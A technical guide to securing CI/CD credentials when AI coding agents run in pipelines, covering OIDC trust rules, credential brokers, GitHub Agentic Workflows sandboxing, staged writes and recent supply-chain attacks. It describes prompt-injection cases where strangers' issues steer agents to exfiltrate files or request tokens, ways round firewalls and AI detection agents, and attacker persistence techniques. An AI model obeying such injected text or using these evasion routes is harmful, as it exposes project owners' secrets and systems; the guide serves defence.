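GitHub's *OpenID Connect* prints a full example token with more than twenty claims. These are the ones that matter most, filled in for the website project's deployment job:

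| Claim | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The address of GitHub's token service | Who issued the token |
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | The audience, meaning the service the token is for |
| `sub` | `repo:example-org/website:environment:production` | The subject, a one-line identity for the job |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The branch |
| `event_name` | `push` | The trigger |
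| `job_workflow_ref` | `example-org/deploy/.github/workflows/site.yml@refs/heads/main` | The reusable workflow that defines the job |
| `iat` and `exp` | 12:00 and 12:05 | When GitHub issued the token and when it expires |

The five-minute life matches GitHub's own examples, where the expiry time is 300 seconds after the time of issue.

A valid signature proves only that GitHub issued the token. By default, GitHub uses the same issuer address for every repository on its platform, so a stranger's repository can get a token with a valid signature and the same issuer. The workflow that requests the token chooses the audience, so the stranger can match that too. Only claims about the job, such as the subject, distinguish the website project from other repositories. GitHub tells owners who connect AWS that they must set at least one condition, or untrusted repositories could request access to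 their cloud resources.

GitLab CI and Azure DevOps issue similar tokens, according to *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025). A GitLab job lists the tokens it needs under the keyword `id_tokens`, with an audience for each, and GitLab puts them in the job's environment variables. A process in that job can therefore read a token without requesting one. The subject claim in GitLab's tokens also has a different format from GitHub's, so an owner who moves a project from GitHub to GitLab has to rewrite the trust rules.

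### From a broad trust rule to a narrow one

The table lists five subject conditions the owner could put in the trust rule, from loosest to strictest. An asterisk matches any text.

| Subject condition | Jobs that can use the production role |
|---|---|
| `repo:example-org/*` | Any job in any of the organisation's repositories, on any branch |
| `repo:example-org/website:*` | Any job in the website repository, including jobs started by pull requests |
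| `repo:example-org/website:ref:refs/heads/main` | Any job on the main branch that names no environment |
| `repo:example-org/website:environment:production` | Any job that GitHub lets into the `production` environment |
| `repo:example-org/website:environment:production:job_workflow_ref:example-org/deploy/.github/workflows/site.yml@refs/heads/main` | Only jobs in that environment that run one particular reusable workflow |

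In each case the job also needs permission to request a token.

Robert often finds the first rule in audits, usually because someone wanted a single rule that would work everywhere in the organisation. With that rule in place, an attacker who takes over any forgotten test repository can use the production role.

The third rule is a poor choice for a project that runs an agent, because GitHub's default subject does not include the name of the job or the workflow. A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue runs on the main branch, as does the release workflow. If an issue-sorting agent's job is allowed to request identity tokens, those tokens will have the same subject as the release job's, and AWS cannot distinguish the two jobs by subject.

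Naming an environment in the deployment job fixes this, because GitHub then puts the environment's name in the subject in place of the branch. The deployment job names `production` and the agent's job does not, so their subjects differ. The rule depends on the environment's own protection, such as approval by a named person. Without any, anyone who can edit a workflow can add the environment's name to a job.

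The last rule also fixes the steps the job runs. A reusable workflow is a workflow file that other workflows can call, and this one is in a separate repository, `deploy`. Someone who gains write access to the website repository can still call the workflow but can't edit it. They may be able to influence what it does, though, if it runs a build script from the website repository.

GitHub does not include the reusable workflow in the subject by default, but its *OpenID Connect reference* explains how an administrator can add it with a template. The template changes the whole subject, so GitHub advises adding the matching condition in the cloud account first. Otherwise the cloud may reject the next deployment's token. Robert warns that a subject in the wrong format blocks a deployment without a clear error message. This may be one reason owners leave broad patterns in place once they work.

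Organisations with many repositories end up with many trust rules. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* calls this policy sprawl and lists it among the main drawbacks of federation, because separate mappings for each job or repository become hard to audit. GitHub is previewing a feature that may help by letting administrators label repositories with properties, such as the team that owns them, and including those labels in the token. One rule can then cover every repository with a given label, but the rule's owner has to know who is allowed to set that label.

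### When somebody else takes over a name

If a token's subject contains only names, a stranger can obtain the same subject after an organisation gives up its GitHub name. The stranger can register that name, create a repository with the old repository's name, and receive tokens with the old subject. A cloud account that still trusts that subject would give the stranger access.

GitHub (2026) responded in April by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject. Its first version joined each name to its number with a hyphen. Names can contain hyphens, so a stranger could try to register a name that looked like another project's name and number combined. BoostSecurity, which researches build pipeline security, described the problem in *Sleeper Squats*. GitHub now uses the @ sign, which cannot appear in a name.

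Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have subjects such as `repo:example-org@123456/website@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. Older repositories keep the previous format until their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them. If an owner copies a trust rule from an older project into a new one, the rule will therefore not match. GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies host themselves, does not have the new format.

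### How long the credential lasts

AWS credentials issued for a job last one hour by default and at least 15 minutes, and the role's owner can raise the maximum to up to 12 hours. AWS can't detect when the job has finished, so its reference doesn't support the description in GitHub's overview of a cloud token that is valid only for a single job and then expires automatically. Google Cloud and Azure have their own limits, which an owner must look up separately.

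Setting the login step to request 15-minute AWS credentials limits only a thief who takes those credentials after the step has run. AWS lets the caller choose the lifetime, up to the role's maximum, which the owner cannot set below one hour. A process that steals the identity token before it expires can therefore exchange it for AWS credentials that last a full hour.

The same problem affects session policies, which are extra restrictions that a caller can attach when it requests the credentials. A login step can use one to narrow what the session may do, but a thief who makes a separate exchange will leave it out. The role's own permissions apply in both cases, so the owner should put the important restrictions there.

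### Publishing packages without a stored token

Package registries offer a version of federation called trusted publishing. A package's owner tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish it. When that workflow runs, it presents an identity token from the CI platform, and the registry lets it publish the new version. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, accept tokens from GitHub and GitLab.

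The last mistake in the Cline case was that someone revoked the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. Trusted publishing would have prevented this because the project would have had no stored publishing tokens to mix up.

Trusted publishing did not protect TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Writing for the project in *Postmortem*, Linsley (2026) says nobody stole an npm token. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker instead published through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing arrangement, without modifying the publishing workflow.

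The attack began with a workflow that ran a stranger's code under `pull_request_target`. That code saved altered files to the build cache, much as in Khan's attack on Cline. According to Appwrite, a maintainer later merged an unrelated, harmless pull request, which started the release workflow, and that workflow loaded the altered files from the cache. The malicious code then found the runner program, read the identity token from its memory and used the token to contact npm directly.

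npm correctly verified that the token came from GitHub and belonged to the right repository and workflow. A narrower trust rule would not have stopped the attacker, who was inside the one job that the rule was written to allow. Trusted publishing probably made the clean-up easier, since it left the attacker with no long-lived npm token. But the malicious versions were published under TanStack's genuine identity, and they were built to steal credentials from the people who installed them.

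### Three ways to supply a credential

Some services do not support federation. For example, the website project's current hosting company may accept only a fixed key. In that case, the owner can keep the key in the CI platform or move it to a secret store and have the job fetch it when it runs.

| | Static secret in the CI platform | Static secret fetched at run time | Credential issued for the job |
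|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lasting secret is | CI platform | Secret store | Nowhere |
| What a process on the runner can steal | The secret | The secret | The identity token or the temporary credential |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until someone rotates or revokes it | Until someone rotates or revokes it | Typically minutes to hours |
| Where the owner controls access | Repository and organisation settings | Secret store | Trust rule and role |
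| What the owner can audit | Which runs referred to the secret | Each retrieval | Each exchange, often with the job's subject |

The secret store in the middle column has advantages. If twelve repositories use the same key, the owner can replace it once in the store, and every job will get the new value on its next run. The store can deny the key to a job that doesn't need it. It can also record each retrieval, which helps the owner work out after a theft which jobs had a copy.

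A job can log in to the secret store through federation. GitHub's reference includes an example rule for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, that accepts only one subject. If the job instead logs in with a password kept in the CI platform, the project still has a static secret there, and that password may give access to the whole store.

But once the job has fetched the key, the runner holds the same long-lived secret as before. A stolen copy stays valid for as long as it would if the job had got the key from GitHub. The store's log will record that the deployment job fetched the key at 14:02, but not that a hijacked agent in the same job read it a minute later. The CI platform also may not mask the key in the job's log unless the workflow registers it for masking.

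Some secret stores can create a temporary credential for each job, such as a database account that the store deletes after an hour. Such credentials belong in the right-hand column, even though they come from a secret store. For a service that accepts only fixed keys, fetching the key at run time is still better than copying it into every repository, but it doesn't protect the key from code inside the job.

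### Whether federation solves the problem

Even where a team has adopted federation, Robert now asks what code can run inside a job that has `id-token: write`.

GitHub cannot restrict permission for requesting tokens to one step of a job. The runner keeps the address and password for these requests in two environment variables, so an agent that runs before the cloud login can still request a token.

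Attackers in the Megalodon campaign of 18 May 2026 sought GitHub identity tokens as well as stored keys. StepSecurity reports that within six hours they planted malicious workflows in 5,718 commits that looked like the work of build bots. The workflows collected the tokens and keys and sent them to an outside server.

Accounts of the attack differ on how it spread. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack*, which relays the findings of the security firm SafeDep, describes it as worm-like and suggests that maintainers accepted the malicious commits. StepSecurity says the attackers pushed straight to the default branch of projects with weak branch protection, without needing a maintainer's approval. Phoenix Security's *MEGALODON_CI* also describes attackers who already had write access, through a stolen token or account. The StepSecurity and Phoenix Security accounts are probably more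 accurate, since both are technically detailed and they agree that the attackers had write access.

The campaign placed a malicious file in 5,561 repositories, but they may not all have lost secrets. Wiz, another security firm, found two variants. One ran whenever someone pushed code or opened a pull request. The other replaced an existing workflow and ran only when someone started it by hand, so it may never have run in some projects. StepSecurity does not give a count of successful thefts, and it reports no case of the attackers using a stolen identity token to enter a cloud account.

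Phoenix Security found that the replacement workflow gave itself the `id-token: write` permission, so the attackers could have added it even if a project using federation had withheld it from all its jobs. The defence against someone who can edit workflow files has to be in the cloud account's trust rule. A rule that accepted any job on the main branch would have accepted the attackers' job, since they had pushed to main. Robert therefore prefers a rule that names an environment where a person has to approve each job, because the malicious workflow could not then have obtained a production token unnoticed.

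### Turning an hour into lasting access

Someone who steals a one-hour credential can keep access after the hour ends if the credential's role is allowed to create another credential that does not expire.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes how attackers went from a developer's machine to full control of a company's cloud account in less than 72 hours. First, a compromised npm package stole a GitHub personal access token from the machine. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* describes the remaining steps. The token gave the attackers access to the company's code repositories, and they abused the trust between GitHub and the cloud account to get temporary credentials. The role behind those credentials had far more permissions than it needed, and the attackers used it to set up new infrastructure and give themselves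 administrator rights. They then took data from production systems.

The company's federation worked as designed in the sense that the attackers didn't need to steal a stored cloud key. They got in with a long-lived GitHub token, and the role's excessive permissions allowed the rest of the attack.

By November 2026 attackers had automated this. The security company Aikido discovered a campaign that began on 10 November and named it wfx-loot. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to test whether they could write to 61,764 repositories, and that at least 1,835 repositories ran the malicious script and lost credentials. AndreyEx's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, a Russian summary of Aikido's findings, says the script could exchange GitHub identity tokens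 for temporary sessions in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud.

The script then tried to make its access permanent. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), it created long-lived AWS keys and changed the trust rule of an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it. In Azure, it added federated credentials to the victim's applications, so a workflow in the compromised repository could keep signing in after the owner had replaced every token.

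The Azure method is the most worrying because it leaves no stolen secret to revoke. The attackers get back in through a trust rule, the same mechanism the owner adopted to replace stored keys. An owner who responds to a theft by rotating secrets will miss this rule, so the credential inventory should list trust rules as well as keys. It is unclear how many cloud accounts the attackers changed this way. Aikido says the script could change an account only where the stolen credentials had the necessary permissions.

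The website project's deployment role needs permission to upload files and perhaps clear a cache, but not to create users, issue keys or edit trust rules. If the owner withholds the last three permissions, a thief who steals an hour of access cannot use the role to extend it. The thief can still replace the website during that hour, and visitors may be harmed before anyone notices, but the owner then only has to restore the website instead of searching the whole cloud account.

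### Keeping production identity out of the agent's job

In all of these cases, the malicious code ran inside a job that could obtain the credential, or the attackers could create such a job. A stranger's pull request can make an agent that reads it act like that malicious code, without the stranger stealing an account or changing a workflow file. So the agent's job should not have permission to request a production identity.

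On GitHub, the simplest way to do this is to leave `id-token: write` out of the agent's job. The deployment job can have the permission, since it runs on another machine and names the `production` environment. A maintainer has to set the permission for each job rather than for the whole workflow.

Some agents may need the permission for another reason, such as reaching a language model through the company's cloud account. The permission does not restrict which service the token is for, so an agent that may log in to the model's account can also request a token addressed to the production account. Only the production role's trust rule can then prevent the agent from using that token to log in. The owner should therefore give the agent a separate role that can only call the model, and make sure that no production rule matches the subject of the agent's job. A rule based on the main branch could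 easily match it by accident.

Amp, which makes a coding agent, argues that giving agents an identity can make them safer. *Secrets of the Orb* explains that each of Amp's "orbs", the sandboxes where its agents work, can now use short-lived tokens to prove its identity to other services. Each token records the user and the conversation it came from, so an auditor can trace a request to a person. Amp uses this system to let its own staff's orbs read the company's production logs.

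This is Amp's description of its own product, but the design is sensible for an agent that takes instructions from employees. It is better than pasting a log-reading key into every sandbox, and the role can read the logs but not change anything. But logs can contain customers' data, and the website project's review agent reads text from strangers and posts public comments, so giving it the same access would break Meta's Rule of Two. The review agent doesn't need a cloud identity to review a pull request. If its job lacks the permission, GitHub won't issue a token, even if text in the pull request leads the agent to request one.

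## Letting the agent use a service without holding its key

The website project's review agent doesn't need the deployment key or a cloud identity, but it does need access to its model. The harness sends the model provider a request at every step of the task, and the provider rejects requests that lack a valid key. In a private repository, the agent also needs a token to read issues or earlier commits through GitHub's API. A job that runs an agent therefore has to use at least one credential the whole time the agent is working, and a hijacked agent could steal it during that time.

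A credential broker is a separate process that holds the credential and makes authenticated calls for the agent:

1. The agent sends a request without a credential to the broker's local address.
2. The broker checks the request against its rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.
4. The service answers the broker, which passes the answer back to the agent.

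In an example from ZenML, which makes software for running AI pipelines, an agent requests a page from `wiki.local`, and a proxy container adds the wiki's token before forwarding the request. The agent receives the page without ever having access to the token.

### The parts of a GitHub Agentic Workflow

GitHub Agentic Workflows has been in public preview since 11 June, according to GitHub (2026). A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub designed the product assuming that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has.

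The compiled job divides the runner into containers, which are groups of processes that the operating system keeps apart on one machine.

| Part | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | Runs the harness and the agent's commands | No model key |
| Firewall | Connects the agent to the internet and blocks domains that are not on the workflow's list | None |
| Model API proxy | Adds the model key to requests | Model key, or a short-lived replacement |
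| Tool gateway | Starts the tool servers and passes the agent's calls to them | Credentials for the tools |
| GitHub tool server | Reads from the repository | GitHub token |

GitHub has changed how it forces traffic through the firewall. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes packet-filtering rules that redirect the agent's web traffic there. GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners* describes the current default, in which the agent's private network can reach the internet only through the firewall. This is safer because a mistake in the filtering rules no longer opens a direct connection.

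The agent also needs compilers, interpreters and whatever else earlier steps have installed. In the design GitHub published in March 2026, the agent has read-only access to the runner's own disk, with empty folders covering selected paths. GitHub chose this over reinstalling everything inside the container, which would have meant opening the firewall to more addresses.

GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent can write to the home folder, the workspace and `/tmp` but can only read system folders. GitHub hides the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker, because an agent with access to it could start a new container with the whole disk attached.

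### Following one model call

Suppose the review agent uses Claude and the maintainer has stored an Anthropic key as a repository secret. According to GitHub's *Authentication Architecture*, when the job starts, the program that sets up the containers reads the key from the runner's environment and passes it only to the proxy. The agent container gets the proxy's address on the private network and a placeholder instead of the key, so that tools that check for a key will still start.

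Claude Code sends its request to the proxy's address without encryption, so the proxy can edit it. The proxy removes any authentication headers, adds the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The firewall lets the request through because `api.anthropic.com` is on the workflow's list. Anthropic's answer returns by the same route.

Removing the agent's own headers also helps prevent the theft of files. An attacker could put their own Anthropic key in an issue and tell the agent to upload the project's private files to the attacker's account. A firewall that checks only the domain would allow that upload. The proxy prevents it by replacing the attacker's key with the project's, but only if the agent has no other route to Anthropic. Since the firewall has to allow Anthropic's domain for the proxy to work, an owner should test whether a command in the agent container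 can reach that domain without going through the proxy.

The project can also avoid storing a model key. GitHub's *Authentication* describes federation with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's Azure, in which the proxy exchanges a GitHub identity token for a short-lived credential. The proxy renews the credential after three-quarters of its lifetime so that a long task does not fail partway through.

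Federation requires the `id-token: write` permission, which an agent's job should normally not have. Granting it is safer here because GitHub gives the address and password for requesting identity tokens to the proxy and keeps them out of the agent container. An agent that escaped the container could still get them, so the production role's trust rule should exclude this job.

### Following one repository read

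To read an issue, the agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The call goes through the firewall to the gateway, which passes it to the GitHub tool server in another container. The server uses its GitHub token to fetch the issue.

The owner can use a GitHub App to supply that token. In that case, the workflow creates the token when it starts, with the permissions the job declares, and revokes it at the end even if the job fails. By default, the token covers only the current repository. For agents that use GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, another proxy can run the commands with the same token and restrict which repositories they reach. The agent can't post its review directly through either route, because a later job uses its own credential to make any writes the agent requests.

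The gateway can refuse a call or remove parts of the response. GitHub's example configuration lets the agent read issues, list commits and search code, but not delete a repository or change its branch protection. In public repositories, the gateway also hides content from the agent by default unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it.

This filter keeps many prompt injections away from the agent, but it also hides the contributions that the website project wants reviewed. A trusted reviewer can let a single pull request through by adding an approval label. If the maintainer lowers the threshold to have the agent review every pull request automatically, strangers' text will reach the agent again. The gateway filters only tool calls, so it may not catch text that reaches the agent another way, such as through files in the checkout.

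### Credentials that can still reach the agent

GitHub advertises on the product's home page that the agent has "0 secrets", but in June 2026 its *Authentication Architecture* listed the job token among the agent container's environment variables. A small library deletes the variable from a process's environment after the process first reads it. This makes the token harder to find in a list of running processes, which is how Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review worked. However, the process that reads the variable still gets the token.

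The harm from this is limited because the agent's job has read-only permissions by default, but a thief could copy a private repository's code until the token expired.

A secret that the project adds itself could do more damage. According to *Sandbox Configuration*, the agent container receives all the job's environment variables. GitHub excludes the usual names for model keys, but may not exclude a name the project invented, such as `SITE_DEPLOY_KEY`. GitHub warns that a secret set at the top level of a workflow can become visible to the agent, and that custom steps need separate review.

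The agent can also read any cloud credentials file or SSH key in the home folder, unless GitHub covers that path. The broker protects only the credentials that go through it, so the owner still has to remove the others.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic host their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic also run coding agents on their own machines. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for Codex in the cloud described a simpler approach, in which a setup script can use the project's secrets, for instance to download private packages, and OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts. This needs no broker and works well for a key that the job needs only once. However, the script must not leave a copy of the key behind, which can easily happen because package managers often save passwords in a settings file.

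Removing secrets early does not help with a service the agent needs during its work, such as a Git server. Anthropic described a proxy for this case when it introduced Claude Code on the web in October 2025. The sandbox contains a limited credential that only this proxy accepts. The proxy checks the credential and the Git operation, including whether a push goes to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

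Anthropic's proxy therefore checks who is calling. GitHub cautions that its model proxy offers no such protection against code already running in the agent container. If the website's review agent installs a package with a malicious install script, the script can't steal the key, but it can send requests to the model at the project's expense because the proxy treats them like the agent's own.

### Choosing a boundary between the agent and the key

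A broker keeps the key secret only if the agent cannot read the broker's memory or files. The table compares four ways to isolate the broker from the agent, from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | What an attacker has to get past | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Child process without secret variables | Ordinary file permissions, which often allow access to the parent process | Almost none |
| Container | The operating system's kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings | Docker, network rules and some incompatible tools |
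| MicroVM | The virtual machine software | Hardware support, more set-up and sometimes extra credentials |
| Separate host | The broker's network interface | A second machine, slower requests and a way to identify the caller |

The attacks on Copilot and Claude Code Action got past the first kind of boundary because secrets removed from shell commands were still readable in another process.

Containers are much stronger, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel. Attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws, according to the University of Cambridge's guidance for developers. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker has to break out of the hardware-enforced virtualization first.

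An earlier GitHub design document justified using containers partly because the runner is already a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects GitHub and its other customers, but it does little to protect the model key, because the key is inside the same machine as the agent. An agent that escapes from its container may find the key in the proxy's environment or the runner program's memory.

GitHub has since added microVMs as an option. According to Docker (2026), GitHub Agentic Workflows has supported Docker Sandboxes, which are Docker's own microVMs, since July. GitHub's home page lists two other kinds, Cloud Hypervisor and NVX, as previews on compatible machines.

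Docker tested its version on an ordinary GitHub-hosted runner, using a small Java program with a deliberate bug. The agent had full administrator rights inside the microVM and started its own PostgreSQL database for the tests. It found that the program accepted the same email address twice if only the capitalization differed, fixed this and proposed a change to two files. The run took 11 minutes and 16 seconds. Docker was demonstrating its own product and did not attack it, so the test shows only that an agent can do useful work inside the boundary.

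Starting a database like this is a good reason to choose a microVM. Many test suites start their own containers, and Docker, quoting its documentation, warns that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon". A microVM has a private copy of Docker, so the agent never needs the runner's. A review agent that only reads code doesn't need to start containers, so the default container may be enough.

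Using the microVM adds to the credential inventory. Docker's example needs a Docker username and access token, which the maintainer stores as repository secrets. On self-hosted machines, the microVM also needs hardware virtualization.

Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the credential proxy separately from the virtual machine, and an owner should treat them as separate protections too. If a job passes the model key into a microVM, the agent can read it there without escaping, so a plain container without the key protects it better. According to Docker, Docker Sandboxes therefore keep the real key outside the microVM and give the agent a placeholder.

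If the broker runs on a separate host, the key is not on the agent's machine, so even an agent that takes full control of that machine can't read it. But the broker then receives requests over a network and has to identify which job sent each one. GitHub is experimenting with something similar for Copilot. Its *Frontmatter Reference* describes an option to authenticate through a token broker that uses identity federation, and the compiler warns users who enable it that the option may change.

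Developers can also move the commands instead of the key. RWX's *Give Your Coding Agents a Cloud Sandbox* describes a setup in which the agent stays on the developer's machine and its commands run in the cloud. The harness can hold the model key while untrusted code runs elsewhere. However, every tool that touches project files also has to run in the cloud, because a tool left on the developer's machine creates the kind of gap Microsoft found in Claude Code.

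### What a broker guarantees

As long as the boundary between the agent's sandbox and the broker holds, code in the sandbox cannot read the key from the broker and copy it. That code can still use the key's authority, because the agent needs that authority to do its work.

Whether a broker can keep keys from the agent also depends on the service. If the service repeats the key in an error message, a broker that checks only requests will pass it to the agent. A service may also issue new keys. If the broker holds a cloud credential that can create access keys, a hijacked agent can request one, and the broker will return it. The original credential is still secret, but the attacker now has a key that works without the broker.

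A broker would not make it safe to let the review agent use the website's deployment key. A stranger could no longer copy the key, but could still persuade the agent to replace the live site through the broker. If the agent had to upload previews, the broker could allow only uploads to the preview address. That would be reasonable, though a separate upload job is simpler and does not rely on the broker's rules being right.

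The guarantee is still worth having. In the invented example earlier, a stolen key worked for 45 days on average. With a broker, the attacker can use the key's authority only while a job is running, or 8 minutes at a time in that example. The attacker also has to go through the owner's systems, where the proxy and the gateway record the requests. With a copied key, the attacker can work from anywhere, and the project would have to rely on the service's logs to find out what happened.

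An attacker can still do lasting harm in those minutes, and how much depends on the requests the broker allows.

### Limiting what the agent can do through the broker

GitHub's firewall lets the owner list permitted domains, but an attacker can still send a secret out through a permitted site, as in Guan's Copilot attack and Meged's Hugging Face route. GitHub excludes covert channels like the Hugging Face route from its threat model for Agentic Workflows, so owners shouldn't rely on the firewall to stop them. Any domain the agent doesn't need is worth removing from the list.

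A broker should permit only specific operations, not everything the credential allows. The gateway's list of tools does this for GitHub. For other services, the owner may have to write rules that distinguish a read from a deletion. A read-only credential is better if the service can issue one, because the restriction still applies if the broker's rules contain a mistake.

If the tool server holds a personal access token that covers a whole organisation, a stranger's issue in the public website repository could lead the agent to read a private repository and include its code in a public answer, even though the token stays secret. Limiting the GitHub App to the website repository prevents this, and the proxy for `gh` commands can apply a second limit.

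By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows stops each run at 1,000 AI credits ($10) and each workflow at 5,000 credits ($50) in 24 hours. Isbarov and colleagues' expensive pull request cost $1.11 per run, so a stranger could start about 45 such runs before reaching the daily limit. GitHub then skips the agent, which protects the budget but also lets the stranger block everyone else's reviews for the rest of the period. Limiting how many runs one outsider can start would help prevent this, and the owner should also set a spending limit at the model provider.

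### What a broker costs

The first difficulty is that some tools expect a key on the machine. Many programs that call a model let the user change the address they contact, and a placeholder key is enough for tools that check only that a key exists. A tool may not work if its address is fixed or if it strictly checks the key's format.

Some services do not accept a key in a header. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires the caller to sign each request with the key. A broker for such a service has to compute the signature from the contents of the request instead of just adding a header. GitHub's proxy can do this for Amazon's model service, but a team that writes its own broker would have to implement signing itself.

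A broker may also not support the way a project pays for its model. For example, GitHub Agentic Workflows does not support signing in to Claude with a subscription, so a project that pays by subscription needs a separate API key or federation.

GitHub's hosted runners already have most of what the containers need. Self-hosted runners must use Linux and Docker, which excludes Windows and macOS builds. On Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, a helper container has to run with full privileges to start Docker. An owner who adds this helper to protect the model key should check what else on the cluster it could reach.

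The broker also becomes a target, since it gathers credentials in one place. GitHub limits the damage by denying the model proxy special system privileges and capping its memory and number of processes. The gateway is more exposed because it holds the credentials for the agent's tools, receives requests the agent has written, and uses the Docker socket to start containers. An attacker who took over the gateway could probably control the rest of the runner.

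Keeping the keys in a gateway is better than giving them to the agent, because an attacker has to find a flaw in the gateway instead of persuading the agent to reveal them. GitHub starts a new proxy and gateway for each job, so they hold only that job's credentials. If a company instead runs one central broker for 50 repositories, it has fewer copies of each key to look after, but a single flaw could expose all the keys. The broker should at least require each job to prove its identity, and the company should keep production credentials elsewhere.

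## Separating the agent's job from release and deployment

The website project's agent uses its model throughout a run, so the project needs a broker for the model key. Reviewing a change never requires access to the live site, so the owner can move the deployment credential to a separate job on another runner instead of brokering it. The agent's work then reaches production only as text or code that somebody has checked.

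### The layout, job by job

GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends separating planning from applying, with an approval between them. For the website project, the full path from a pull request to the live site looks like this:

1. **Agent job.** The agent gets a read-only job token and reaches its model through a broker. It writes its result to a file, which may contain a review comment, a list of labels or a patch (a line-by-line description of changes to the code).
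2. **Write job.** On a fresh runner, a script written by the maintainers checks the file against fixed rules. It then performs only the writes that those rules allow, such as posting one comment on the pull request that started the run.
3. **Review.** A maintainer reads any proposed code and merges it into the default branch.
4. **Build job.** A new runner checks out the merged code, installs the dependencies and builds the site, without any production credential.
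5. **Deployment job.** Another runner waits for approval, takes the built files, obtains a temporary credential and uploads the site.

The write job applies fixed rules in ordinary code, so persuasive text that could change a model's answer can't change whether a label appears on a list.

The write job needs its own machine because an agent that can run commands may alter a program that a later step uses, or leave a process running that waits for the write token to appear. On a persistent self-hosted runner, both jobs may run on the same machine, in which case defining them as separate jobs in the workflow file does not isolate them.

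Many projects build and deploy in one job, so every dependency's installation scripts run in the same job as the deployment credential. If the build runs in a separate job, the deployment job only has to run an upload tool.

The deployment job references the `production` environment. GitHub can hold the job and withhold the environment's secrets until a named person approves it. The owner should also restrict the environment to the default branch. Approval is still necessary because a run started by `pull_request_target` would pass that branch check. GitLab projects can build the same layout from jobs in successive stages, with the deployment credential in a variable limited to the production environment.

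### Staged writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

A maintainer can write the first two jobs by hand or generate them with GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub calls its version of staged writes "safe outputs".

Suppose an agent has fixed a failing test. It can't open a pull request itself, so it calls a tool that saves the request in one file and the code changes in another. After the agent finishes, a separate step searches these files for the workflow's secrets and replaces each one with its first three characters followed by asterisks. Like log masking, this step misses secrets the agent has encoded.

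The workflow then passes the files to the write jobs, each of which has only the permissions it needs for its kind of write. For example, the job that adds comments can write to issues, while the job that opens pull requests can write to the code. One reason GitHub gives for this design is that a hijacked agent could flood a project with pointless issues or post harmful links, even without stealing secrets. The write jobs therefore limit the number of writes as well as their type, and they can remove web addresses from the text.

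These are some of the defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*:

| Write the agent may request | Default limit per run | Restriction a maintainer can add |
|---|---:|---|
| Add a comment | 1 | Hide the workflow's older comments |
| Add labels | 3 | A list of permitted labels |
| Create an issue | 1 | A fixed title prefix |
| Open a pull request | 1 | A list of files it may change |
| Close pull requests | 10 | A lower limit |

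A maintainer has to enable each type of write, so a review workflow that only needs to post comments should enable only comments. The list of permitted labels is optional, but without it, an outsider who steers the agent could apply any label in the repository, including one that starts another workflow.

Before the write jobs run, a detection job looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. By default it uses a second AI agent, which has no write access and can only pass or fail the files. According to GitHub, this agent uses the same AI engine as the first, with a prompt about security. An attacker who has manipulated the first agent may be able to make it output text that manipulates the second. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to this job, but the fixed rules protect better.

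GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent "cannot directly modify repository state". This is fair if the runner's isolation holds and the maintainer has given the agent no other write token. The agent can still influence the repository indirectly through the files it passes on.

### What the official texts require

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for building software securely. Its strictest build level in version 1.2 is Build L3. At this level, the build platform signs provenance, a record of how it built each package, and must keep the signing key out of the environment that runs the user's build steps. The platform must also create a new environment for each build and prevent one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses.

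An agent in a workflow counts as one of the user's build steps, so it should not be able to reach the signing key on a platform that meets Build L3. But this rule protects the platform's secrets, not the project's. SLSA explicitly leaves producers free to run "a risky or insecure build", so a project could put its deployment key where an agent can reach it and still meet Build L3. If the agent then tampered with the package, the provenance would accurately name the project's workflow as the builder.

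Moving the deployment credential to its own job applies SLSA's principle to a secret that SLSA does not cover. Provenance can still make a stolen publishing key less useful to a thief. SLSA's *Build*, an overview of the levels, explains that a thief with such a key would also have to carry out a difficult attack on the build process. This protection works only if the registry or the user's installer rejects packages without valid provenance. It would help less in a case like TanStack's, where the malicious code ran inside the genuine release workflow.

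NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) recommends that workflows triggered by an outsider's pull request to a public repository either run without network access, special privileges or secrets, or wait for a maintainer's approval. An agent can't fully meet the first condition because it has to contact its model, but a broker and a strict firewall can bring it close. Requiring approval is easier but offers weaker protection, because it does nothing once an approved run has started.

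NIST's rule applies to pull requests from outside contributors. Maintainers should treat pull requests from the project's own agent the same way, even though they come from inside the project, because a stranger's issue may have prompted the agent to write them.

NIST says a project with a secure build process should be able to require that whatever it deploys came from that process. In the website project, the deployment job can enforce this by accepting only files from the build job and checking their digital fingerprint.

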